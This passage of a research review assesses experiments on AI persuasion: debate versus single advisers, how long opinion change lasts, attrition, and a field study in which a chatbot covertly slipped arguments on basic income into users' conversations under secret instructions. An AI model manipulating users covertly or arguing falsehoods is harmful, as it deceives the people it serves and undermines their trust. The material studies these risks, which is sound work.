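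Debate helped mainstream judges by making them less likely to give up a right answer. They did so in 8.6 per cent of debates, compared with 22.9 per cent of sessions with a single adviser. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 per cent of sessions under both methods. A study that counted only changes of mind would find the single adviser more influential, at 38 per cent of sessions against 24, but would not show that the extra changes were all from right answers to wrong ones.

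The single adviser's average effect combines two large, opposite effects. The published results give accuracy separately for sessions in which the adviser was right or wrong, which allows an estimate of how far each kind of advocacy moved people. The table shows changes in the percentage of correct answers.

| Judges | Adviser argued for the truth | Adviser argued for the falsehood | Sum of the two | Debate |
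|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +22 | −23 | −1 | +7 |
| Mainstream | +23 | −35 | −12 | +7 |
| Sceptical | +21 | −11 | +10 | +7 |

Overall, a lone adviser moved people about as far towards a falsehood as towards the truth. If the two effects simply added up, a debate between opposing advisers would have left accuracy about where it started, but accuracy rose by 7 points. This suggests that the debate format itself helped people reach the truth. However, all of that benefit came from mainstream judges. Among sceptics, accuracy after a debate was slightly lower than the sum of the two one-sided effects would predict.

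These figures are raw changes, because the experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing an adviser. The 896 sessions came from 68 people, so the subgroup estimates are less precise than they would be from 896 independent sessions. A debate also contained twice as many AI contributions per round as a session with one adviser, so some of its benefit may have come from the extra information.

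Judges often deferred to the adviser, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement with the adviser often triggered resistance. When a mistaken adviser contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge switched to the wrong one about half the time. Judges' confidence was also unreliable after talking to one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and someone who knew nothing and always answered "50 per cent" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to a single adviser.

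### How often the adviser is wrong

Debate looks good in this comparison partly because the adviser was wrong about half the time. In the sessions with a single adviser, judges finished with 84 per cent of answers correct when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If an adviser is right in a share q of cases, and people respond to it in the same way, their accuracy will be

84q + 37(1 − q) per cent.

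When q is about 0.7, this reaches the 70 per cent that judges achieved with debate. People would therefore do at least as well with a single adviser that was right three quarters of the time, and they might trust it more if they knew its record.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar situation by asking 192 people to answer difficult questions with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of them. They told participants that the model was usually, but not always, correct. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely. Seeing both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

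An evaluator choosing a study aid would want the best average accuracy with the model as it normally behaves, but one worried about manipulation should care more about the cases in which the AI argues for something false. Hearing the other side helped in those cases in both experiments. The risk of being misled may grow with better models. Recchia and colleagues cite earlier work by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

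### Human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one. Each person then judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

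Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote their arguments at the same time, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers didn't let one copy reply to the other within a round, because an earlier study had found that this could favour the second speaker. They also swapped the order of the arguments, which produced 200 debates from 100 pairs of statements.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate (p = 0.028), while with a single adviser it went from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, a change well within chance. The debate group started 10 points lower, which makes the contrast less secure. If its judges had just guessed again, their accuracy would have drifted up towards 50 per cent. The two groups finished 9 points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with about a hundred people in each experiment.

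In another experiment, people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might have to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related subjects, but the evidence for this is weak because the increase was not statistically significant.

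AI judges responded inconsistently to debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. In most other settings the models gained little. They started at about 85 per cent, which left them less room to improve than people who started at 41, so the results don't cleanly compare how well humans and machines judge arguments. In the COVID-19 study, AI judges instructed to imitate particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for the humans. Evaluators who use a model in place of a human audience therefore need to check it against people who hear both sides too, because a model that matches people on one-sided messages may still judge competing arguments differently.

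### When the participant supplies the other side

Experiments on political opinions have come close to a two-sided test without adding a second AI advocate. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), 469 Americans argued with an AI, either for or against their own view. Those who defended their own view heard counterarguments from the AI. Compared with writing an essay alone, this exchange reduced opinion polarisation on the issue by 0.43 SD and hostility towards the other side by 0.33 SD. Opinions on three issues that the conversation had not covered did not change.

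These participants were already arguing the opposing case themselves, and the AI still shifted their views. But an ordinary person may be easy to out-argue, so the result does not show how the AI would have done against a well-informed advocate for the participant's side.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by talking to one of three chatbots. One opposed whatever view the participant expressed, another supported it, and a third presented arguments from both sides without taking a position. People who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions most over the discussion, but trusted their chatbot less. A balanced chatbot is an easy way to expose people to both sides, but it isn't designed to look for the weak point in an argument as an opponent would. Opinion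 change in this experiment also depended on a conversation with another person, which makes the chatbot's effect harder to isolate.

None of these experiments contains all four groups. To find out whether chatbots that persuade people about policy would keep their advantage against opposition, researchers would need to expand the standard experiment to include a chatbot that argues the opposite of each position and a group that hears both sides.

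### When one-sided exposure is the right test

A two-sided test would be unrealistic for some of the situations that worry evaluators. A private assistant that slips arguments into its answers has no opponent, because nobody outside the conversation knows what it wrote. Kalla ran a test of this kind with a chatbot that 3,160 people had agreed to use. They used it for four weeks, to build trust, before it began covertly arguing for a universal basic income, which Kalla chose partly because few people were paying attention to it. Participants could still think of objections or come across them elsewhere, but so could people in the control group. People who use one assistant seldom hear a second one argue the opposite, so adding one would have made the test less realistic.

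Hackenburg and colleagues note that people now call AI systems into political arguments on social media, where other users can reply. A model that is persuasive in private conversations may be less persuasive there. The group that hears both sides provides the more relevant estimate of persuasion in these public arguments.

However, an evaluator shouldn't treat the one-sided effect as the most a chatbot could achieve. In the invented example, the supporting chatbot added 10 points alone and 11 against an opponent. An opponent can help a persuader by arguing badly or by drawing attention to an issue on which the persuader has the better case.

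In an election, some voters might meet one campaign's chatbot, some the other's, and some both. Suppose 30 per cent hear only the case for a policy, 20 per cent only the case against, 10 per cent both and 40 per cent neither. With the effects from the example, average support across the electorate would change by

0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.7 points.

One-sided experiments can provide the 10 and the 8, but the 3 requires a group that hears both cases. The percentages depend on which chatbots people choose and what they discuss with them.

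## How long the change lasts

Most of the effects described so far come from answers people gave within minutes of a conversation. To calculate retention, researchers put the opinion questions to the same participants again in a follow-up wave, without another conversation:

retention = (treated − control at follow-up) ÷ (treated − control just after the conversation)

Suppose the treated and control groups both average 50 before the conversation. Just after it, the treated group averages 60 and the control group stays at 50. A month later the averages are 57 and 53. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, so retention is 40 per cent. In a study that followed only the treated group, the gain would shrink from 10 points to 7, and retention would appear to be 70 per cent.

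The immediate and later effects should be measured in the same people. If the immediate effect was 10 points in the whole sample but 8 among those who returned for the follow-up, dividing the returning group's later effect by 10 would overstate the decay.

### Steady decay or a quick drop

In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. In one set of conversations 36 per cent of the immediate effect remained, and in another 42 per cent. If the decay is exponential, meaning that the effect loses the same proportion of what is left every day, these figures imply a half-life:

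half-life = days elapsed × ln 2 ÷ −ln(retention)

For 30 days this gives about 20 days at 36 per cent retention and 24 days at 42 per cent.

A single follow-up can't show whether the effect decayed exponentially or fell to about 40 per cent of its original size within a few days, as people forgot the details, and then stayed there. The difference matters when estimating what a campaign could achieve. If a chatbot talks to voters a week before an election, exponential decay leaves about 80 per cent of the effect on polling day, while a quick drop leaves about 40 per cent. Ten months later, exponential decay leaves almost nothing, but the plateau still leaves 40 per cent.

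In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their contest between AI and skilled humans, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), or about 14 per cent of its original size. The most likely explanation is that opinion change fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards, but this rests on comparing two experiments that used different models.

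The September follow-up alone can't show how the effect changes over time either. The median delay was ten months for the first two studies and five for the study with professional canvassers, so any difference in effect between the two delays could come from differences between the studies rather than from time. Researchers could measure the change over time by randomly assigning participants to a follow-up after a day, a week, a month or three months. Surveying everyone at all four points would require fewer participants, but each survey would remind them of the conversation.

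### What remained after conversations with chatbots

Two other projects set out to reduce extreme or unfounded opinions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had a chatbot argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used one to move Americans towards the middle of a scale on support for Ukraine. The table compares their follow-ups with those of the persuasion experiments.

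| Study | Delay | Returned | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla, attitudes to social media | 3 weeks | 86% | 60% of the effect |
| Walter, first experiment | 29 days on average | 70% | A significant effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | – | 36% and 42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | Over a month | 84% | 34% by one method, 26% by another |
| Costello and colleagues (2024) | 2 months | – | An effect still present |
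| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 69% | 14% of the effect |

The figure for social media comes from a side experiment that Kalla ran before the eight weeks of covert persuasion. Participants were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a favourable view of it or a balanced one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 SD, and the effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

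The 34 per cent for Lin and colleagues is a regression slope of 0.34 for candidate preference, not retention as defined above. They regressed each person's change between the first rating and the follow-up on that person's change during the conversation. A slope of 1 would mean that individual changes lasted in full, and a slope of 0 would mean that they did not last at all.

They chose this method because it detects small lasting effects more easily. In their simulations, it found a significant result in 85 per cent of the settings they tried, against 41 per cent for a direct comparison of the groups at follow-up. But in those simulations, every change during the conversation came from the treatment. Real people also change their answers for other reasons, and the slope counts those changes too. Suppose a chatbot raises ratings by 3 points and the effect later vanishes, while people in both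 groups also move about 10 points up or down during the session for other reasons and stay there. The slope would be about 0.98, even though none of the persuasion lasted.

The results for vote choice suggest that this is a practical problem. Just after the conversation, people who had heard the case for Trump were 2.2 points more likely to intend to vote for him than people who had heard the case for Harris. At follow-up they were only 0.04 points more likely, even though the slope of 0.63 suggests strong persistence. For Harris, the slope was lower, at 0.50, but nearly the whole difference remained, 2.97 points out of 3.06. Both follow-up estimates have margins of about 2.5 points either way, so they are too imprecise to show that one case lasted and the other did not. For candidate preference, a direct comparison put retention at 26 per cent, which was not significantly different from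 zero.

Small studies sometimes report no decay. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment on how ready 400 people were to admit that they might be wrong. The retention ratio after 14 days was 1.02, but the confidence interval also allows a loss of about half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a larger effect after two weeks than immediately, but that comparison involved about 50 people and left out two outliers, and the later result was only just significant (p = 0.043). Delayed "sleeper" effects are possible, but random error can easily make a small study's second estimate larger than its first.

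### AI and human persuasion months later

Human persuaders' effects had also faded by September 2026, from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI's effects might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages left people little time to think of counterarguments. The results gave no sign of that, but they also don't show that AI persuasion fades more slowly, because the estimate of the human effect was too imprecise to distinguish 5 per cent retention from 14 per cent.

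The AI's fundraising advantage over canvassers had disappeared about four and a half months after the original appeal, when participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser, down from 14.7 pence more in the original appeal, and the remaining difference was well within chance. This doesn't affect a charity that collects the money on the day, unless it hopes those donors will give again.

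Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as politeness to the researchers. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were real persuasion. It does little to show whether the 11 points that disappeared were persuasion or politeness, because both fade over time.

### Conspiracy beliefs

The conspiracy dialogues are the best-known case of AI persuasion that seemed not to fade. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory talked to GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief in it fell by 20 per cent on average. The article in *Science* reported that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". In a later archive of corrected data, Costello, Pennycook and Rand write more cautiously that the effect "remained 2 months later". An effect that "remained" could be much smaller than one that was "undiminished",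 so the headline claim is no substitute for an estimate of how much of the effect lasted, with its margin of error.

Further experiments have replicated the immediate effect. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a debunking conversation, compared with 1.4 points in the control group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, applied the method to one of the oldest families of conspiracy theories.

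Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether debunking one theory would protect people against the next. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered participants' belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with a chat about an irrelevant topic.

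Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman was found hiding on Trump's property, and the researchers surveyed the earlier participants about the new event. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most of the public. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment asked 872 returning participants about a shooting at a Michigan church. Those who had had the debunking conversation were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy, though they scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies in general, a barely significant difference (p = 0.044). Both follow-ups measured whether the effect spread to new subjects, so they don't show how much of the change in the original belief lasted.

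If debunking does outlast political persuasion, one reason may be that people who give up a false theory rarely hear anyone argue for it again, while voters hear from both parties every week. Another may be that true arguments survive checking better than the mix of true and false claims that persuasive chatbots produce. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of conversation with the same participants, delay and control group.

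### Moving people towards the middle

In Walter's first experiment, 811 Americans who did not already favour keeping support for Ukraine at its current level talked with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. After talking with a version that argued for the middle position, people were 0.39 points closer to the middle of the seven-point scale, relative to the control group. Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before. The abstract calls the effect a reduction of 20 percentage points, but this does not mean that a fifth of participants changed their minds.

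The control chatbot had instructions to make people feel validated and more confident in their view. If it succeeded, it kept some people from drifting towards the middle, so the measured effect is larger than it would have been against a control chat about holidays.

For the follow-up, Walter recontacted people under a different researcher's name, with a new survey design and unrelated questions mixed in, so that few would connect the survey with the chatbot. The effect was still significant. People who had changed their answers only to please the first researcher would have had little reason to repeat them.

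His second experiment, on immigration, compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they shifted their partner's view, and with a written list of the same arguments. He found no significant difference between the three. But the experiment had no untreated group, and he had again excluded people who started at the midpoint, so regression to the mean would move the average towards the middle in all three groups even if none of the arguments worked.

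### A year after America in One Room

The Dallas deliberative poll had follow-up surveys in July 2020, October 2020 and after the November presidential election. By July, ten months after the event, participants had moved most of the way back to where they started on the liberal–conservative scale that Fishkin and colleagues built from the 26 polarised questions. The small differences that remained largely disappeared in comparison with the control group. The later surveys did not repeat the policy questions.

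In October, Joe Biden led Trump in voting intentions by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers also report significant differences in actual voting behaviour. The gap in votes is puzzling because the weekend's effect on policy opinions had worn off.

The proposed explanation is a "civic awakening", in which the weekend event changed how people engaged with politics, and that engagement then changed their votes. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. Just after the weekend, they were no better than the control group at naming the party in control of each house of Congress, but ten months later they were better, which suggests they had kept learning on their own.

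I find the evidence for engagement more convincing than the 24-point gap. The gap compares the groups at a single wave, and the control group was somewhat more conservative from the start. To address this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a model that predicts a person's vote from their characteristics before the event. The model predicted most participants' votes well but underestimated support for Biden among those who had begun slightly left of centre. This underestimate is better evidence of an effect than the raw gap, though the model can adjust only for differences the survey recorded. The evidence for the last step is weaker still, because nobody randomly assigned people to follow the campaign. Some may have followed it closely because they had already settled on a candidate.

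Another America in One Room event, held online, covered voting and elections. NORC followed up with more than 500 participants about three months later.

| Proposal or statement | Before | After | 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places and during counting | 49% | 72% | 59% |
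| Audit a random sample of ballots in every election | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make chief election officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| "I have opinions about politics that are worth listening to" | 65% | 75% | 74% |

Participants kept all of the increase in support for audits, about half of the increase for restoring voting rights and less than half of the shift on challenges. Total support for election officers stayed stable, but the parties diverged. Republican support rose from 49 to 55 per cent and fell back to 50, while Democratic support rose from 52 to 59 and then to 60. Participants' sense that their opinions were worth hearing lasted almost in full, which fits the idea of a civic awakening.

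These opinions seem to have lasted better than those from Dallas, and the organisers suggest that deliberation may have especially lasting effects on opinions about the rules of democracy. But the follow-up came after three months, compared with ten in Dallas, where participants had by then lived through most of a presidential campaign. The published list also leaves out the opinions that faded most, because it includes only proposals on which the change was still significant compared with the control group after three months.

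Fishkin and colleagues point out that a deliberative poll can serve its original purpose even if the changes in opinion fade, because that purpose is to advise policy makers on what the public thinks when the arguments are fresh. Fading matters more to anyone who hopes these polls will change how a society thinks.

### People who do not come back

Attrition can change a retention figure even when the researchers measure everyone who returns perfectly. Suppose a conversation has an immediate effect of 10 points. At follow-up 70 per cent of participants return, and among them the effect is 4 points. If the missing 30 per cent kept none of their change, the effect across the original sample is

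0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 points.

If they kept all of it, the effect is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 points.

Retention could therefore be from 28 to 58 per cent, assuming the people who left were as strongly persuaded at first as everyone else. Lin and colleagues calculated the pessimistic case for their own study by giving the missing 16 per cent their original ratings, which lowered the slope for candidate preference from 0.34 to 0.25.

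Loss that differs between the groups is more dangerous, because it can create an effect where none exists. For example, a study might have 100 people in each group, half with a rating of 70 and half with 30, after the persuasion has worn off completely. All the control participants return and average 50. In the treated group, 20 of the people with a rating of 30 stay away because they disliked being argued with. The remaining 80 average 55, so the study reports a lasting effect of 5 points.

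One remedy is to trim the group with the higher return rate until the rates match. Removing 20 control participants from the bottom of the scale raises the control average to 55 and gives an effect of zero. Removing 20 from the top lowers it to 45 and gives an effect of 10. These two estimates are called Lee bounds, after the economist David Lee, and here they include the true effect of zero. The method assumes that the treatment doesn't make some people more willing to return and others less willing.

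Another remedy is to weight each returning person by the inverse of her estimated chance of returning. Someone with a 50 per cent chance counts twice, standing in for a similar person who stayed away. Costello and colleagues did this for their follow-up on the second attempt on Trump's life, and the results held. After the Kirk experiment, they found some evidence that returning depended on which conversation people had and on what they believed afterwards. Weighting can correct for that only as far as the recorded characteristics explain who returns.

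Equal return rates make bias from dropout less likely but don't rule it out, because different kinds of people may leave each group in equal numbers. Walter found that the immediate effect was nearly the same among participants who later returned as in the full sample, so those who returned were not unusually persuadable. This check can't show whether those who left forgot more. Hackenburg and colleagues found similar return rates for the AI and human conditions, and the AI's advantage remained when they used weighting and bounds to account for dropout.

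### Events and debriefings between waves

A longer delay leaves more time for outside events, and some of these change the effect instead of moving both groups equally. Suppose a chatbot persuades people to support hospital reform by telling them about a scandal, and a month later the scandal is widely reported in the news. The control group learns about it too and comes to support reform as much as the treated group does. Measured retention then falls to zero, even though the treated group hasn't forgotten anything.

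The Covid-19 pandemic arrived between the Dallas weekend and its follow-ups. If deliberation had made participants judge the Trump administration's response more harshly, the pandemic could explain their votes. Fishkin and colleagues compared participants and controls with similar starting opinions and found no difference in how they rated the federal response. The pandemic is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap between the two groups' votes, but other events that year could still have contributed to it.

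Before the follow-up, researchers debrief participants and may warn them that some of the chatbot's claims were false. Corrections have reversed conspiracy beliefs induced by a chatbot, so this warning could also undo some of the persuasion. The follow-up would then measure only the persuasion that remained after the warning. A campaign would send no such correction, so its effects might last longer than the published figures suggest.

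Postponing the debriefing until after the follow-up would solve the measurement problem, but it could leave participants believing false claims for weeks, and those who never return might not read the correction. A safer design would restrict the chatbot to accurate claims and randomly assign people to an early or a late debriefing. The difference between the two groups at follow-up would show how much of the apparent decay was caused by the debriefing.

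## From a paid conversation to ordinary use

A persuasive message changes someone's mind only if the person encounters it and then finds it convincing. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller called these two steps reception and acceptance. Across a whole population, they multiply:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

The standard chatbot experiment pays people to have the conversation, so the share who have it is fixed at 100 per cent. This is a good way to measure how much the conversation changes their opinions, but not how many people would have it unpaid. If a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 9.4 points, the average that Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025, and one voter in twenty has such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate moves by about half a point.

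The two terms also depend on each other. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive the most political messages but are harder to persuade, because they already have views and notice when an argument conflicts with those views. If these are also the people who discuss politics with chatbots, the effect in ordinary use will be smaller than the effect on paid participants.

### Why experiments find larger effects than surveys

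The American psychologist Carl Hovland described the same problem in 1959. Experiments at the time often found that a message changed the opinions of a third to a half of its audience, but Lazarsfeld's panel in Erie County had found that the 1940 campaign changed the political positions of only about 5 per cent of voters. Hovland thought both results could be right, because the two methods studied different situations.

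An experimenter delivers the message to everyone in the treated group, including people who would never have sought it out. Outside the laboratory, people mostly choose messages they already agree with, so their opinions have little room to change. Experimenters also tend to pick issues on which opinions change easily and to measure the change within minutes, while election surveys track long-held loyalties over months. People who hear a speech at home also discuss it with friends and family, who may reinforce its effect or undo it.

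Hovland compared studies that used different messages and different people. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, came closer to a direct test by matching three survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. Giving people the information in a survey changed their attitudes, but the two real announcements had a discernible effect only among people who had been exposed to them.

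Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters in and around Tallahassee, Florida, half to a field experiment and half to a laboratory one. In the field experiment, half the households received a free Sunday newspaper for a month, and everyone received a questionnaire by post. In the laboratory experiment, people were paid $30 to come to a university campus, and the treated group read four stories from the same newspaper before answering the same questions. The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially on opinions closely tied to the content of the stories.

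Jerit and colleagues suggest forced exposure, participants' awareness of being studied and the shorter delay before the questions as possible reasons for the difference. They found some evidence that the delay mattered, since the difference shrank when the delays were more similar. The people who answered in each group may also have differed, because they still chose whether to travel to campus or return the questionnaire.

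### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

Kalla, Yamil Velez and Julian Nikolovski ran the closest equivalent for AI in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot platform with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the platform rose slightly over that period, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

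In August the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people used a version that covertly argued with them about universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, for eight weeks;
- 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot;
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

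Both kinds of persuasion opposed the participant's starting view. The covert chatbot therefore argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, with the side chosen at random for the few who were neutral. When a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, its private instructions were to add one or two sentences making its case, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. Every participant earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations.

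The researchers chose basic income because it has a low profile and because everyday questions about work and money provide openings to mention it.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat, and then answered the questions again. Everyone chatted about autumn except the group assigned to the openly persuasive conversation. The first set of answers measures the effect of the eight covert weeks, and the second that of the open conversation. About 81 per cent of each group took part, so dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

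| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp | 21 pp |
| Median words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95 per cent interval runs from just below 0 to 0.069 SD, and it is statistically significant only by a preregistered one-sided test, which tests only for movement in the chatbot's direction. The interval for the effect on support for $1,500 a month runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

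The experiment was also a panel, in which seven weekly surveys repeated one of the three questions during the treatment. If small doses of persuasion built up, the difference between the groups should have grown. The weekly differences ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none of them significant, and showed no clear growth. With standard errors of nearly 0.02, these surveys could easily have missed an effect of 0.034 SD, but they would have detected one close to that of the open conversation. Asking the same question so often may also have reduced the effect.

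### From everyone assigned to those reached

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, making the same changes for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations.

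The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person received it. It averages people the argument reached with people it never reached, whose opinions it could not have changed:

intent-to-treat effect = share reached × effect on those reached + share not reached × 0

The effect on those reached is therefore the intent-to-treat effect divided by the share reached. Kalla and his co-authors used a share of 51 per cent instead of 60, because some mentions of basic income did not argue the assigned side. Among people who took the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation that did argue it by 51 percentage points. The calculation is

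0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD,

or 0.068 with unrounded figures (95 per cent interval 0.000 to 0.136). Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect.

The division relies on two assumptions. The first, called the exclusion restriction, is that assignment affects opinions only through the conversations counted as exposure. If the hedged mentions also changed minds, this assumption would fail, and the true effect of the counted conversations would be smaller than 0.068. The second, called monotonicity, is that assignment never prevents anyone who would otherwise have heard the argument from hearing it. This assumption is safe here because fewer than 1 per cent of people using the unmodified chatbot had a conversation that counted as exposure.

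Low exposure explains only part of why the open conversation was roughly ten times as effective as the covert campaign. The campaign reached about half the group. If those people had moved by 0.36 SD, as people did after the open conversation, the intent-to-treat effect would have been about 0.18 SD, five times what the researchers found. The campaign's effect on the people it reached was therefore only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

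### Why the argument did so little when it arrived

One or two sentences in a conversation about something else expose people to much less argument than a conversation devoted to the subject. Timing also favored the open conversation, because people rated basic income immediately after it, while the last covert argument might have come weeks before the survey.

To check how much timing mattered, the researchers looked at people who, in the 24 hours before the final survey, had written something that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. The estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD in this group, compared with 0.087 SD when the opening came in the seven days before the survey. Fading therefore seems to explain part of the gap, although these groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is less secure than the main result. Even at 0.14 SD, the effect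 was only about two fifths as large as that of the open conversation. Some of the remaining difference could be a demand effect.

Weak models are unlikely to be the explanation. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, single conversations about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, its more advanced option. Both shifts were larger than the 0.36 SD among the platform's own users. The two samples differed in many ways, but the gap is a reason for caution in applying Prolific results to voters in general.

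The side experiment on social media shows that hidden instructions can work when people discuss the chosen subject. Every participant discussed social media with a chatbot that followed secret instructions to give either a favourable or a balanced view. The immediate effect was 0.17 SD, and most of it came from two statements about harm, including one that scientists agree social media is bad for mental health. By the final survey, nine weeks after the instructions ended, the effect had shrunk to about 0.03 SD and was no longer significant. The immediate effect fell between the two results for basic income, but this is only a rough guide because the subject was different and the comparison group received a balanced view.

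Kalla and his co-authors also examined whether more opportunities led to more persuasion. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening. The third of users with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. This is weak evidence against a dose effect, because even if every conversation had contributed equally, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, and the experiment was too small to detect that difference.

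### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 SD) and that it was biased (by 0.12 SD). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.11 SD). For comparison, the open conversation raised the sense of being persuaded 1.55 SD above the level in the chat about autumn.

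The researchers conclude that a company that steers its users covertly risks driving them away, but the evidence for this is mixed. Neither trust in the platform nor the number of messages people sent fell. But participants had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid, so their use could hardly have fallen much even if they disliked the chatbot. They had also learned at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary customers.

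Arguing more forcefully would probably make the persuasion easier to notice. The researchers took 437 opening messages from conversations in which the covert chatbot had raised basic income and generated new replies to them under the openly persuasive instructions. An AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones.

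### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign without a popular chatbot of its own has to pay for attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore propose comparing methods by the cost of a lasting change of opinion:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ lasting effect per person reached

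To estimate the lasting effect, they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for policies of this kind by 0.36 points at first and by 0.21 points five weeks later. The video raised it by 0.35 and 0.20. Both raised support for the lower fees specifically by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 percentage points five weeks later.

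The researchers then tried to recruit people for chatbot conversations. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first inviting people to chat without pay and then offering them $1. They also calculated the cost of paying people on Prolific. They compared these methods with a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip.

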